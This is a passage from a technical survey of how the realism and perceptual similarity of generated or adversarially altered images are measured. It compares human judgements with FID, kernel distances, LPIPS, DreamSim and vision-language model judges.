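If people cannot tell generated images from real photographs, they should call both fake equally often. The share of generated images they recognise should therefore be compared with the share of real photographs they call fake. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image as indistinguishable from chance, but 50% is the right comparison only if people call half of all real photographs fake. *DF26* (2026), a study of generated video, compares the two rates. Its participants recognised only 25.2% of the clips from one generator, well below 50%, but they also called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

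By the same comparison, people did notice something about the Gemini images. They called 48.5% of them fake, but only 35.8% of the photographs. This difference sets a minimum for the total variation distance between photographs $P$ and generated images $Q$, because no way of answering can produce a larger difference than TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \geq 0.485 - 0.358 = 0.127.$$

These people would have been right about 56.4% of the time on an even mix of photographs and Gemini images. The ideal observer, who is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, must do at least as well.

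The calculation assumes that the images were random draws from the two sources, that the answers were independent, that people used only the images, and that leaving out the 5% of "unsure" answers did not distort the rates. If the six generators had similar numbers of answers, about 220 concerned Gemini, and sampling error alone would put the difference between roughly 5 and 20 points. The assumption of random draws is the weakest, because Tan and colleagues selected the photographs by hand. $P$ therefore represents photographs this team would have chosen, not evidence photographs in general. TV also counts differences unrelated to realism. For example, the photographs kept their original proportions while the generators used set formats, so a viewer could have been right without noticing anything unrealistic.

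Accuracy also gives only a minimum for TV. At chance accuracy, that minimum is zero, which every pair of distributions satisfies, so it cannot show that the distributions are close. In the training experiment, people were right about 57% of the time on single StyleGAN2 portraits before training, and about 68% of the time on new ones afterwards. If half of the images in each test were fake, the minimum TV rose from 0.14 to 0.36, although the generator had not changed. Training had helped people notice differences that most of them had missed before.

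None of these experiments tested whether people thought the generated images showed what they were meant to show. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each real photograph, then used the descriptions to generate images. If a generator had put the dent in the wrong car door, a participant who answered "real" would still have counted as fooled.

### Faces that people judge more real than photographs

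Kim and Kim cite earlier work on "AI hyperrealism", which found that people judged some generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they did real faces. They also cite a study in which people rated generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones.

If a generator matched the distribution of photographs exactly, people would judge its images to be real as often as they do photographs. A higher rate therefore shows that the generated images have a different distribution, and an observer who knew about the effect could do better than chance by reversing their usual answers. Hyperreal faces match what people expect photographs to look like rather than the distribution of actual photographs, and judgments of "real" measure how well an image fits those expectations.

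The effect does not extend to all generated faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* analysed data in which people accepted as real 85.7% of real portraits but only 15.3% of those from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Roca and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that people now associate a polished look with AI.

The same expectations can lead people to mistake real photographs for generated images. Of the more than 1,000 images in the Microsoft quiz, only three had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs. The hardest, which only 12.6% of players judged correctly, shows American soldiers in Afghanistan beside a helicopter. The light and colours look unusual, and the fast shutter makes the rotor blades look still.

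## Automatic realism scores compared with human ratings

A team training an image generator may want to check several times a day whether the images are improving, which is too often to ask human raters. Most teams therefore use a program that compares the generated images with photographs and returns a score. This score can replace human ratings only if it ranks images, or the generators that made them, roughly as people would.

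### The Fréchet distance

The most widely used score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which dates from 2017. It relies on Inception-v3, a neural network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs and encodes each image as 2,048 numbers. A program computes the mean $\mu_r$ and the covariance $\Sigma_r$ of these representations for a set of real photographs, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the generated images. The covariance records how much each of the 2,048 numbers varies and how they vary together. The Fréchet distance is

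$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower value is better.

If the representation were a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term would be $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, which is a square, so

$$\mathrm{FD} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

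Suppose four photographs have the values 4, 4, 6 and 6, and four generated images have 5, 5, 9 and 9. The photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The distance is $(5-7)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 5$.

The formula treats each set as if it followed a bell curve, which its mean and covariance describe completely. For sets with other distributions, the distance can be badly wrong. For example, half of the photographs might have the value −1 and the other half 1, while one in eight generated images has the value −2, one in eight has 2, and the rest have 0. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the distance is zero. But the sets share no values, so an observer who knew which values belonged to each set could tell every generated image from every photograph.

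The score also needs many images. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, point out that reliably estimating the covariance of 2,048 numbers takes far more than 2,048 images, and the usual practice is to generate 50,000. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found in an ImageNet experiment that FID clearly separated synthetic from real images only with more than 2,000 samples.

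### Kernel distances and neighbourhood counts

Kernel distances do not assume a bell curve. They use a function $k$ that measures how similar two representations are, and compare the average similarity within each set to the average similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{KD} = \mathbb{E}[k(g, g')] + \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(g, r)].$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are different generated images, and $r$ and $r'$ are different photographs. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. The differences that the distance can detect depend on $k$. KID, the usual version with Inception representations, uses a cubic polynomial, which for single numbers can be written as $(xy+1)^3$. Expanding this shows that the distance compares only the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. The two sets above are symmetrical around zero, so all three averages agree and the kernel distance is zero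 as well. With the bell-shaped kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the distance is about 0.15.

A single distance cannot show whether a generator's images look wrong or merely lack variety. Researchers therefore also use four scores that count neighbours. Each photograph's neighbourhood extends to the $k$-th nearest of the other photographs, where $k$ is often 5.

- Precision is the share of generated images that lie in the neighbourhood of at least one photograph.
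- Density counts how many photographs' neighbourhoods contain each generated image, divides by $k$ and takes the average.
- Recall swaps the roles, so it is the share of photographs that lie in the neighbourhood of at least one generated image.
- Coverage is the share of photographs that have at least one generated image in their own neighbourhood.

Precision and density are meant to capture realism, and recall and coverage to capture variety. In an invented example with $k=2$, the photographs are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the generated images are at 7, 13 and 16. The photograph at 10 is so isolated that its neighbourhood runs from 2 to 18 and contains all three generated images, so precision is 100%. The generated images are also far apart, so the neighbourhood of the one at 7 runs from −2 to 16 and contains every photograph, which makes recall 100% too. Yet the generator has produced nothing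 near the four photographs from 0 to 3. Density is only 0.5 and coverage 20%, because a single isolated photograph can add little to either.

### Scores for a single image

All of these scores compare sets of images, so, like the divergences, they are poorly suited to judging a single image. Replacing one of 50,000 images with an attacked version would move the mean representation by only 1/50,000 of the change in that image's representation. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) contrasts FID and KID with scores for individual images, such as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

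These three are full-reference scores, which compare an image with a particular original. PSNR, for example, is computed from the average squared change in the pixel values:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{average squared change}}.$$

If every pixel value in an 8-bit image changes by 8, the average squared change is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 decibels, whatever the change looks like. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) tested such scores by rendering a copy of a real photograph at three levels of realism. LPIPS and FID were among the scores that followed perceived realism best. But the test used a single scene and worked only because the renderings were meant to match an existing photograph. A flawless photograph of a different subject would do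 badly on any full-reference score, because these scores measure similarity to a particular image.

A no-reference score is computed from the image alone. One approach treats an image as a collection of small patches and compares their average features with those of patches from many photographs. Theis sees an obvious limit to this approach, since a realistic image need not resemble the average of all images. A photograph of a cloudless sky would be an example.

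In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score an image's texture without a reference image. They started with a network that had learned to tell real textures from generated ones, then trained it further on photographs in which some regions had been damaged with blur, noise or filtering. The network learned to estimate, for each location, how likely it was that the texture was undamaged, and an image's score is the average of these estimates. Two sets of real ImageNet photographs averaged 0.92, and the output of twelve generators averaged between 0.68 and 0.87. The score separates the real sets from the generated ones, but Xu and colleagues compared only their set-level distance, not this score, with human ratings, so it remains unclear whether people would rank individual images in the same way.

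### The 2023 comparison with human error rates

The largest test of these scores against people is *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023). It used images from 41 generators trained on four datasets: CIFAR10, ImageNet, the FFHQ portraits and a set of bedroom photographs. Each of the 1,036 participants was assigned to one generator. They practised on 40 images, then judged whether 200 images were real, and learned the correct answer after every judgement. Half of the 200 were real. The design followed HYPE, which also used the share of wrong answers as its measure. The study gathered more than 207,000 answers.

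Stein and colleagues compared the error rates with 17 automatic scores. FID tracked realism poorly across the eight bedroom generators. If it had tracked realism well, generators with a lower FID would have had higher error rates.

| Generator | Type | FID | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| ADM with dropout | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
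| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% |
| Unleashing Transformers | Transformer | 3.58 | 20.9% |
| iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% |
| Consistency model | Consistency | 8.27 | 15.5% |

A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). If FID agreed with human judgment, the correlation here would be close to −1, but these figures give +0.17. The generator with the best FID was one of the easiest for people to identify as fake. Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human error rates and any common Inception-based score on any of the four datasets except CIFAR10, whose images are tiny. Diffusion models produced the most realistic images on every dataset except the portraits, yet FID often ranked them below GANs.

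FID also depends on variety, which the raters did not judge, so a generator could in principle produce realistic images but deserve a poor FID. When Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet, the GAN GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, even though the variety of its images within each class was further from that of the real photographs. Lack of variety therefore couldn't explain the ranking. The researchers also found no sign that raters were mistaking rare photographs for fakes.

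The main problem was the representation. When Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, the distance correlated well with human error rates. DINOv2 is a network trained on 142 million unlabeled images, largely by matching different views of the same picture. Changing the formula made much less difference, since Fréchet and kernel distances on the same representation ranked the generators almost identically. Even on the better representations, high precision did not reliably correspond to high human error rates.

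Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 after testing it and eight other networks on the same generators and human answers. They had other reasons too, including maps of which parts of an image influenced each network. But a network chosen this way tends to look better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

### What ImageNet classes do to the score

A year earlier, *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) explained why Inception is a poor choice. Inception represents an image as 2,048 numbers, and one simple calculation turns them into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The numbers therefore mostly encode which classes the image resembles, and they may omit anything that doesn't help with classification.

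ImageNet has no class for people, so when Inception processes a portrait, its top-ranked class is usually an accessory such as "bow tie" or "seat belt". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added one portrait at a time to a set of 49,999 generated portraits and found that the regions with the most influence on FID were mostly outside the face.

They then tested how far FID would fall if the generated images merely matched the photographs in such classes. They generated 250,000 portraits without changing the generator, weighted the portraits to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 according to those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, and on a collection of places it fell from 12.96 to 3.59, a drop of 72%. Portraits with high and low weights looked about equally good, and both groups contained obvious failures. When they used CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, the distance for the selected portraits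 fell by only 4%. KID was as easy to manipulate as FID.

This can also happen by accident. A "projected" GAN uses a network trained on ImageNet as part of its critic, so its training may reward images that reproduce the right mix of ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared such a model with StyleGAN2 at a similar FID and found many more distorted faces in the projected model's output. The human data of Stein and colleagues fit this explanation. On portraits, Projected GAN and another GAN, InsGen, had the same FID of 3.46, but people were wrong about InsGen's images 25.5% of the time and about Projected GAN's only 12.0%. The two projected models in the bedroom table also have the lowest human error rates of the eight models listed.

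Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for some purposes. A very high value usually means training has failed, and a falling value during a single training run usually means the images are getting better. It is risky to use FID to compare generators with different designs or training methods, as published rankings do.

### Tests on newer generators

Xu and colleagues compared several distances with human judgements on more recent material. They used RAISE, a collection of images that people had rated for realness, and sorted the images into 24 groups by average rating. They also asked 24 people to choose the more realistic texture in 4,800 pairs of images from ImageNet generators. The table shows the rank correlations, which should again be close to −1 because a smaller distance should go with a better rating.

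| Distance | Representation | RAISE | Texture choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception | +0.27 | +0.47 |
| KID | Inception | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| CMMD | CLIP | +0.04 | −0.68 |
| Gram-MMD | DINOv2, texture statistics | −0.69 | −0.60 |
| Gram-MMD | DC-AE, texture statistics | −0.74 | −0.28 |
| TRIG | Xu and colleagues' texture network | −0.75 | −0.75 |

FID does as badly here as it did in 2023, but it was at a disadvantage because the distances were measured against only 1,000 photographs, too few for a good estimate of the Inception covariance. The comparison also favours TRIG, which its own designers were testing, because the second group of participants judged only texture. Even in that group's results, the uncertainty ranges for TRIG, CMMD and the DINOv2 version of Gram-MMD overlap. TRIG's result is also somewhat fragile, since its correlation with the texture choices went from −0.75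 to +0.30 when Xu and colleagues left noise out of the damage used in training.

CMMD matched human ratings fairly well for texture but not at all for the RAISE images, so a single study is not enough to justify trusting any distance. The main comparison did not include the plain Fréchet distance on DINOv2 that Stein and colleagues recommended.

Several recent generators get better FID scores than real photographs do. Yang and colleagues measured the FID between the ImageNet training photographs and 50,000 other real photographs from the same collection and got 1.68. The generators score below 1.5, and a lower score means a closer match to the training photographs. Yet when Yang and colleagues asked people to choose between real photographs and images from the strongest generator they tested, people still preferred the photographs more often.

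### Optimising against a score

A score can rank finished generators correctly and still be a bad target for optimisation. Suppose people dislike two faults, bad textures and badly shaped objects, and a score measures only the first. As generators improve, both faults usually become rarer together, so the score ranks the generators correctly. But changing a generator specifically to lower the score won't necessarily fix the shapes, and may make them worse if that improves texture. The two faults were correlated because of how people normally build generators, and optimising for the score can break that correlation.

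Yang and colleagues provide an unusually direct test because they found a practical way to train a generator on the Fréchet distance itself. Previously, each training step would have needed tens of thousands of images. Their method keeps running averages of the mean and covariance over many recent images and uses only the current batch of 1,024 to decide how to adjust the generator. They trained copies of the same generator to lower the distance on different representations, then measured each copy on all the representations. Apart from FID, the figures in the table are ratios, where 2 means that the generated images are twice as far from the training photographs as other real photographs are.

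| Training target | FID | DINOv2 ratio | MAE ratio | SigLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 |
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The copy trained on Inception has less than half the FID of real photographs, but its distance is still 7.5 times theirs on DINOv2 and 26 times theirs on SigLIP. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 does not solve the problem. The copy trained on DINOv2 scores 2.11 on DINOv2, which is close to real, but 10.88 on MAE. A representation whose scores match human ratings for generators that weren't tuned on it can therefore stop matching them for a generator that was.

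However, the optimisation also improved the other ratios in most cases, and people preferred images from generators trained on three representations at once to images from the original generators. The failure was clearer in a run where the stored statistics were out of date, in which FID fell from 3.31 to 1.22 while the average ratio over six representations rose from 13.70 to 17.67. Yang and colleagues also report that the copy with the lowest FID did not produce the best images, but they judged this by inspecting samples themselves, since the human study used only the generators trained on three representations.

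An attack that includes a realism score optimises against it in the same way. A good score for the attacked image is therefore weak evidence of realism, and a researcher should check the image with human raters, or at least with a score the attack did not use.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can follow written instructions, so a researcher can question it much as they would question a rater. The prompt may ask for a verdict on one image, a grade on a scale, or a choice between two images. To find out whether the answers agree with people's, the researcher needs both for the same images. Graded answers can then be compared by rank correlation. For yes-or-no verdicts, a common measure is Cohen's kappa,

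$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how readily each says yes. Fazlija and colleagues had both people and GPT-4o rate attacked images. Many other attack papers use only the model.

In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked a program that draws a map of lanes and road edges from a car's cameras. Their attack, MIRAGE, encodes a real street scene in a diffusion model and adjusts the encoding until the decoded scene, now with different shadows or wet patches, makes the program miss road edges or invent them. It suppressed 57.7% of the road-edge detections. To support their claim that the altered scenes were realistic, they showed 1,000 images to two fairly small models, InternVL3-8B and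 Gemma-4-E4B, without saying which had been attacked.

The prompt asked the model to act as an expert in driving perception and give a short description of the scene, up to three cues for or against its realism, a YES or NO verdict on whether a driver could plausibly encounter this exact scene, and a confidence from 1 to 5. InternVL3 accepted 79.9% of the MIRAGE images and Gemma 84.4%, compared with 96.5% and 98.5% of the unaltered ones. They accepted 52% and 28% of the images from an ordinary pixel attack, and 8.5% and 0% of those with an adversarial patch.

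InternVL3 rejected 20.1% of MIRAGE's attacked images and 3.5% of the unaltered ones, and Gemma rejected 15.6% and 1.5%, respectively. Both models therefore distinguished the two sets to some extent, although Wang and colleagues call the results comparable. The gaps in acceptance, 16.6 and 14.1 points, both exceed the 12.7-point gap by which Tan and colleagues' participants distinguished photographs from Gemini's images.

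InternVL3 and Gemma agree on which attack looks worst overall but hardly at all on which images look wrong. Kappa between them was only 0.12 to 0.18. At that level, they would have jointly rejected only about 5% or 6% of the MIRAGE images. Wang and colleagues reply that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly all verdicts are the same. That is true of the unaltered scenes, but it can't explain a low value for the pixel attack, where InternVL3 accepted about half of the images and Gemma about a quarter.

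The prompt's wording may have influenced the ranking. It included an instruction to look for "repetitive textures, geometric noise overlays, or high-frequency perturbations", which describes the visible traces of the two rival attacks much better than it describes an oddly placed shadow. Prompts that ask for a comparison can also bias the result, because models often favour whichever item comes first. Researchers can check for this by asking again with the items in reverse order.

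A model's explanation also doesn't guarantee that its judgment is sound. Both models rejected an unaltered photograph with the word "SLOW" painted on the road. Gemma described the lettering as unnatural, and InternVL3 cited an unusual sign reading "MOTS", which is roughly what "SLOW" looks like upside down. In another case, InternVL3 listed geometric noise that suggested digital manipulation but accepted the image with a confidence of 4. Average confidence was above 4 for every type of image, so confidence scores would not have helped identify the mistakes.

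No people rated these images, so the acceptance rates don't show how people would judge them. A model may miss a warped kerb that a driver would spot at once, or it may detect traces that no driver would see. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports the second case for faces. Adding a second model judge offers limited protection, because many vision-language models process images with similarly trained networks and may miss the same flaws. MIRAGE also used CLIP, one of the networks these models often resemble, to steer its changes towards descriptions such as "wet road".

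The approval does support the narrower claim that a system using either of these models with this prompt to screen camera images would let through most of the MIRAGE images and far fewer of the patched ones. To support a claim about drivers, the team could have asked people to rate a random sample of a few hundred of the same images and used their ratings to estimate how often each model was wrong.

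Those people would also need to be asked whether the road edge is still visible in the altered scene, because the attack counts as a success only if it is and the mapping program misses it. MIRAGE tries to keep the edge visible by giving the diffusion model the true road layout, but the prompt covered only whether the scene was plausible. If the diffusion model had replaced a kerb with convincing open asphalt, both judges could have answered YES, and leaving the kerb off the map would have been correct.

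## Machine similarity measures compared with human similarity judgements

The two models that judged MIRAGE's street scenes were not prompted to check whether the road edge was still visible. To check content automatically, researchers often encode the original and altered images with a neural network and measure the distance between the two representations. If the distance is small, they conclude that the image still shows the same thing, as Hu and colleagues do with LPIPS. This conclusion follows only if people also consider images with nearby representations alike.

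Researchers have collected millions of human similarity judgements that can be used to test machine similarity measures. In some experiments people compare photographs of different objects, and in others they compare damaged copies of one picture. Different networks best match people's judgements in the two kinds of experiment.

### The odd-one-out task

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart and colleagues showed people three of these photographs at a time, each of a different kind of object, and asked which was most different from the other two. By 2020 they had 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers. Picking the odd one out also identifies the most similar pair, and it avoids numerical ratings, which people may use differently.

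Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, applied the same task to neural networks. The network encodes the three images as lists of numbers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a program computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|_2\,\|x_j\|_2}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The pair of images with the highest similarity counts as the network's choice, which leaves the third image as the odd one out. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's odd one out matches the person's, and guessing would give 33.3%.

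Suppose a network encodes each image as two numbers, the first high for animals and the second high for green, leafy texture. A dog gets (1, 0), a fern (0, 1) and a green lizard (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity is 0.8 for the lizard and the fern, 0.6 for the lizard and the dog, and 0 for the dog and the fern. The lizard and the fern are the closest pair, so for the network the dog is the odd one out. Most people would presumably pick the fern, which would make the network wrong.

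No network could match every human answer, because people sometimes disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. The candelabra is the obvious choice when grouped with a cat and a dog, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that the best possible predictor would match 67.22% of individual answers.

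### Larger ImageNet networks were no closer to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many networks trained on ImageNet, with and without labels, and several trained on other data. The latter included a very large classifier trained on JFT-3B, a private image collection, as well as CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, which were trained on images with text.

ImageNet accuracy barely predicted odd-one-out accuracy (the correlation was 0.099), and making ImageNet networks wider or deeper did not consistently help. The training objective mattered more. ResNet-50 networks trained for different objectives differed substantially in odd-one-out accuracy, while networks of different designs trained for the same objective scored about the same.

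The team then tried to correct the representations. They multiplied every list $x_i$ by a matrix $W$ and used the products $S_{ij} = (Wx_i)^\top(Wx_j)$ as similarities. The predicted probability that a person finds images $a$ and $b$ the most similar pair in a triplet $\{i,j,k\}$ is

$$\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

A program adjusted $W$ to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for large entries, and the team tested the result on objects left out of the fitting. In the lizard example, a $W$ that halves the second number turns the lizard into (0.6, 0.4) and the fern into (0, 0.5). The similarity of lizard and dog is still 0.6, but that of lizard and fern drops to 0.2. The fern becomes the predicted odd one out, and its probability rises from 36% to 45%.

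This correction helped substantially. Although $W$ was fitted only to THINGS, it also improved agreement with two other sets of judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. The networks therefore already contained much of the information that people use, but weighted it differently. A researcher who reports plain cosine similarity as evidence of unchanged meaning relies on the uncorrected weights.

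After the correction, the image-and-text networks and the JFT classifier reached 60% to 61.5%. VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to the human answers, reached about 64%, but it cannot process new images. The image-and-text networks were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images but scored about the same, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data alone would not close the gap.

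The averages also hid differences in agreement between subjects. VICE describes each image by 45 dimensions, and the team grouped the triplets by the dimension that best accounted for the similar pair. The networks represented food and animals well, but agreement was weak for sports-related and royal objects, especially among networks trained on ImageNet. The ranking of networks also changed with the subject. The image-and-text networks did well overall but were among the worst on vehicles before the correction. A distance that works well on photographs of animals may therefore be a poor check on an attack against a traffic camera.

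### Broad and fine distinctions

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, traced part of the problem to broad categories. They corrected a large pretrained network with a transformation learned from THINGS, this time also fitting how uncertain people were about each triplet. They used the corrected network to sort ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters, drew ten million triplets, and recorded the probability the network assigned to each answer. They then fine-tuned other networks to reproduce these probabilities. No person judged the ten million triplets, so the method, called AligNet, needs only a limited amount of human data.

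To test it, the team collected new odd-one-out judgements at three levels. Some triplets contained broadly different things, some contained things from one category, and some tested the boundary between classes. The table gives odd-one-out accuracies, measured against the answer most people gave.

| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
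| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary between classes | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The 36.1% came from a standard image classifier and is barely better than guessing. Classifiers as a group did very well at class boundaries, so a network can separate lizards from ferns and still represent almost nothing about which broad groups they belong to. Two vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, did about as well as the better uncorrected networks or slightly better.

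Some corrected networks scored higher than the agreement among people. This shows that they predict the majority's choice well, not that they see images as any particular person does. Suppose that 60% of people choose one image in a triplet and 20% choose each of the others. Two people picked at random then agree only 44% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2$), but a program that always gives the most popular answer is right every time by this measure.

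Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a case similar to the invented one above. An uncorrected classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. An attack that replaced a lizard with a fern on the same background might therefore produce an image only a small distance from the original. AligNet moved the lizards away from the plants and towards other animals.

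AligNet tends to bring images from the same broad category somewhat closer together, so a lizard and a snake may become harder to separate. This improves judgements about which images belong together, but it may make it harder to check whether an attacked image still shows a lizard. Anyone using a distance threshold chosen for the original network would also need to set it again.

### Choosing between two distorted patches

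The odd-one-out task compares different objects, whereas most attacks alter a single photograph. BAPPS, a collection of about 484,000 human judgements, is closer to the attack setting. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to test similarity measures on image patches 64 pixels wide.

In the main task, a person sees a reference patch and two distorted versions of it and chooses the one that looks more like the reference. The distortions include traditional ones, faults typical of neural networks, and the output of real image-processing programs. In a second task, people judge whether a distorted patch and the reference look the same or different. A good measure should give the smallest distances to the pairs that people most often call the same.

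For the main task, let $p$ be the share of people who chose the first version, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances a measure assigns to the two versions. Under the rule described in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025), the measure scores $p$ if $d_1 < d_2$, $1-p$ if $d_1 > d_2$, and 0.5 if they are equal. Its overall score is the average over all triplets.

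If four out of five people chose the first version, a measure that also chooses it scores 0.8, and one that chooses the other scores 0.2. If people are evenly split, either choice scores 0.5, so these triplets cannot distinguish a good measure from a bad one. The usual human reference value is 83%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes human performance as the average probability that two randomly chosen people agree. When four out of five people choose the same version, that probability is 0.68, while a measure that follows the majority scores 0.8, so here too a measure could in principle score higher than people do.

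The score also ignores how much a measure's distances for the two versions differ. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by training a small network to predict, from the two distances, the share of people who would choose each version. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) objects that a fair comparison would need a separate network for every measure, which quickly requires a lot of computation.

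Zhang and colleagues found that measures based on neural network representations beat all earlier measures on BAPPS by large margins. This held for different network designs, and whether or not the networks were trained on labels. According to *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023), measures built on ImageNet networks came close to human performance without training on the task. Pixel distance and SSIM often did not match human judgements, which is one reason attack researchers adopted the newer measures.

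### What LPIPS and DreamSim respond to

LPIPS is the measure that Zhang and colleagues built from these representations. It passes both images through a classifier such as AlexNet and records the numbers that several layers produce at each position in the image. At every position it rescales the numbers to a total length of 1. It then adds up the weighted squared differences:

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p} \sum_{c} w_{lc}\,\big(\hat{y}_{lpc} - \hat{y}^{\,0}_{lpc}\big)^2.$$

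Here $l$ is a layer with $N_l$ positions $p$, and $c$ runs over the numbers at one position. If an attack changes the numbers at a position from (3, 4) to (4, 3), rescaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the position contributes 0.08 when the weights are 1. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) contributes nothing, because both become (0.6, 0.8). The classifier had already been trained on ImageNet, and the judgements in BAPPS were used only to set the weights $w_{lc}$.

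Both the formula and the training data bias LPIPS towards texture. The formula compares each position with the same position in the other image, so moving a lizard to the other side of the picture creates differences at both its old and new positions. In BAPPS, both candidates are distorted versions of the same small patch, so the judgements contain little information about pose or the arrangement of objects.

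Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed *DreamSim* to reflect these larger features. They used text-to-image models to make images that resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, such as the pose of an animal, the viewpoint, the colour of the main object or the number of items. People then chose which of two images was more like a reference. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets, and *DiffSim* (2024) used a test set of 2,120 of them. DreamSim uses pretrained networks, fine-tuned on people's choices, to encode each whole image as a single list of numbers. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists.

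*Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, a thesis on the same measure, reports that its scores depend heavily on foreground objects and what they are, though colour and layout also affect them. This makes the measure better suited than LPIPS to checking whether a lizard is still a lizard in a new pose. It could be a poor choice for MIRAGE, where the important object is a road edge that may take up little of the picture and is hardly in the foreground.

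Fu and colleagues also designed the collection so that judgements would be "nearly automatic and shared by all observers". This gives clean training data, but it leaves out borderline images on which people disagree, and an attack is quite likely to produce those.

Researchers also use DreamSim for tasks far from its original purpose. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) built a program that generates new samples of a texture, such as grass or bark, and used DreamSim to compare them with the originals. Their program scored better than its main rival on most of the uniform textures, although it describes a texture with 512 numbers and the rival uses 176,640. A position-by-position measure would give a poor score to two good samples of grass because their blades are in different places. DreamSim avoids that problem, but Fu and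 colleagues fitted it to judgements about objects and scenes, so its scores for textures such as bark may follow human judgement less closely.

### One measure for every purpose

The evidence so far suggests that no single measure matches human similarity judgements in every comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues noted in 2022 that small networks and their middle layers matched people best in experiments with distorted images, while final layers did best on the odd-one-out task, where the network's design hardly mattered. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* cites a result from the same year that more accurate classifiers could do worse on BAPPS. The best layer also varied by network type in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, which found that it was the last layer in every convolutional network tested but a middle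 layer in vision transformers trained on images with text.

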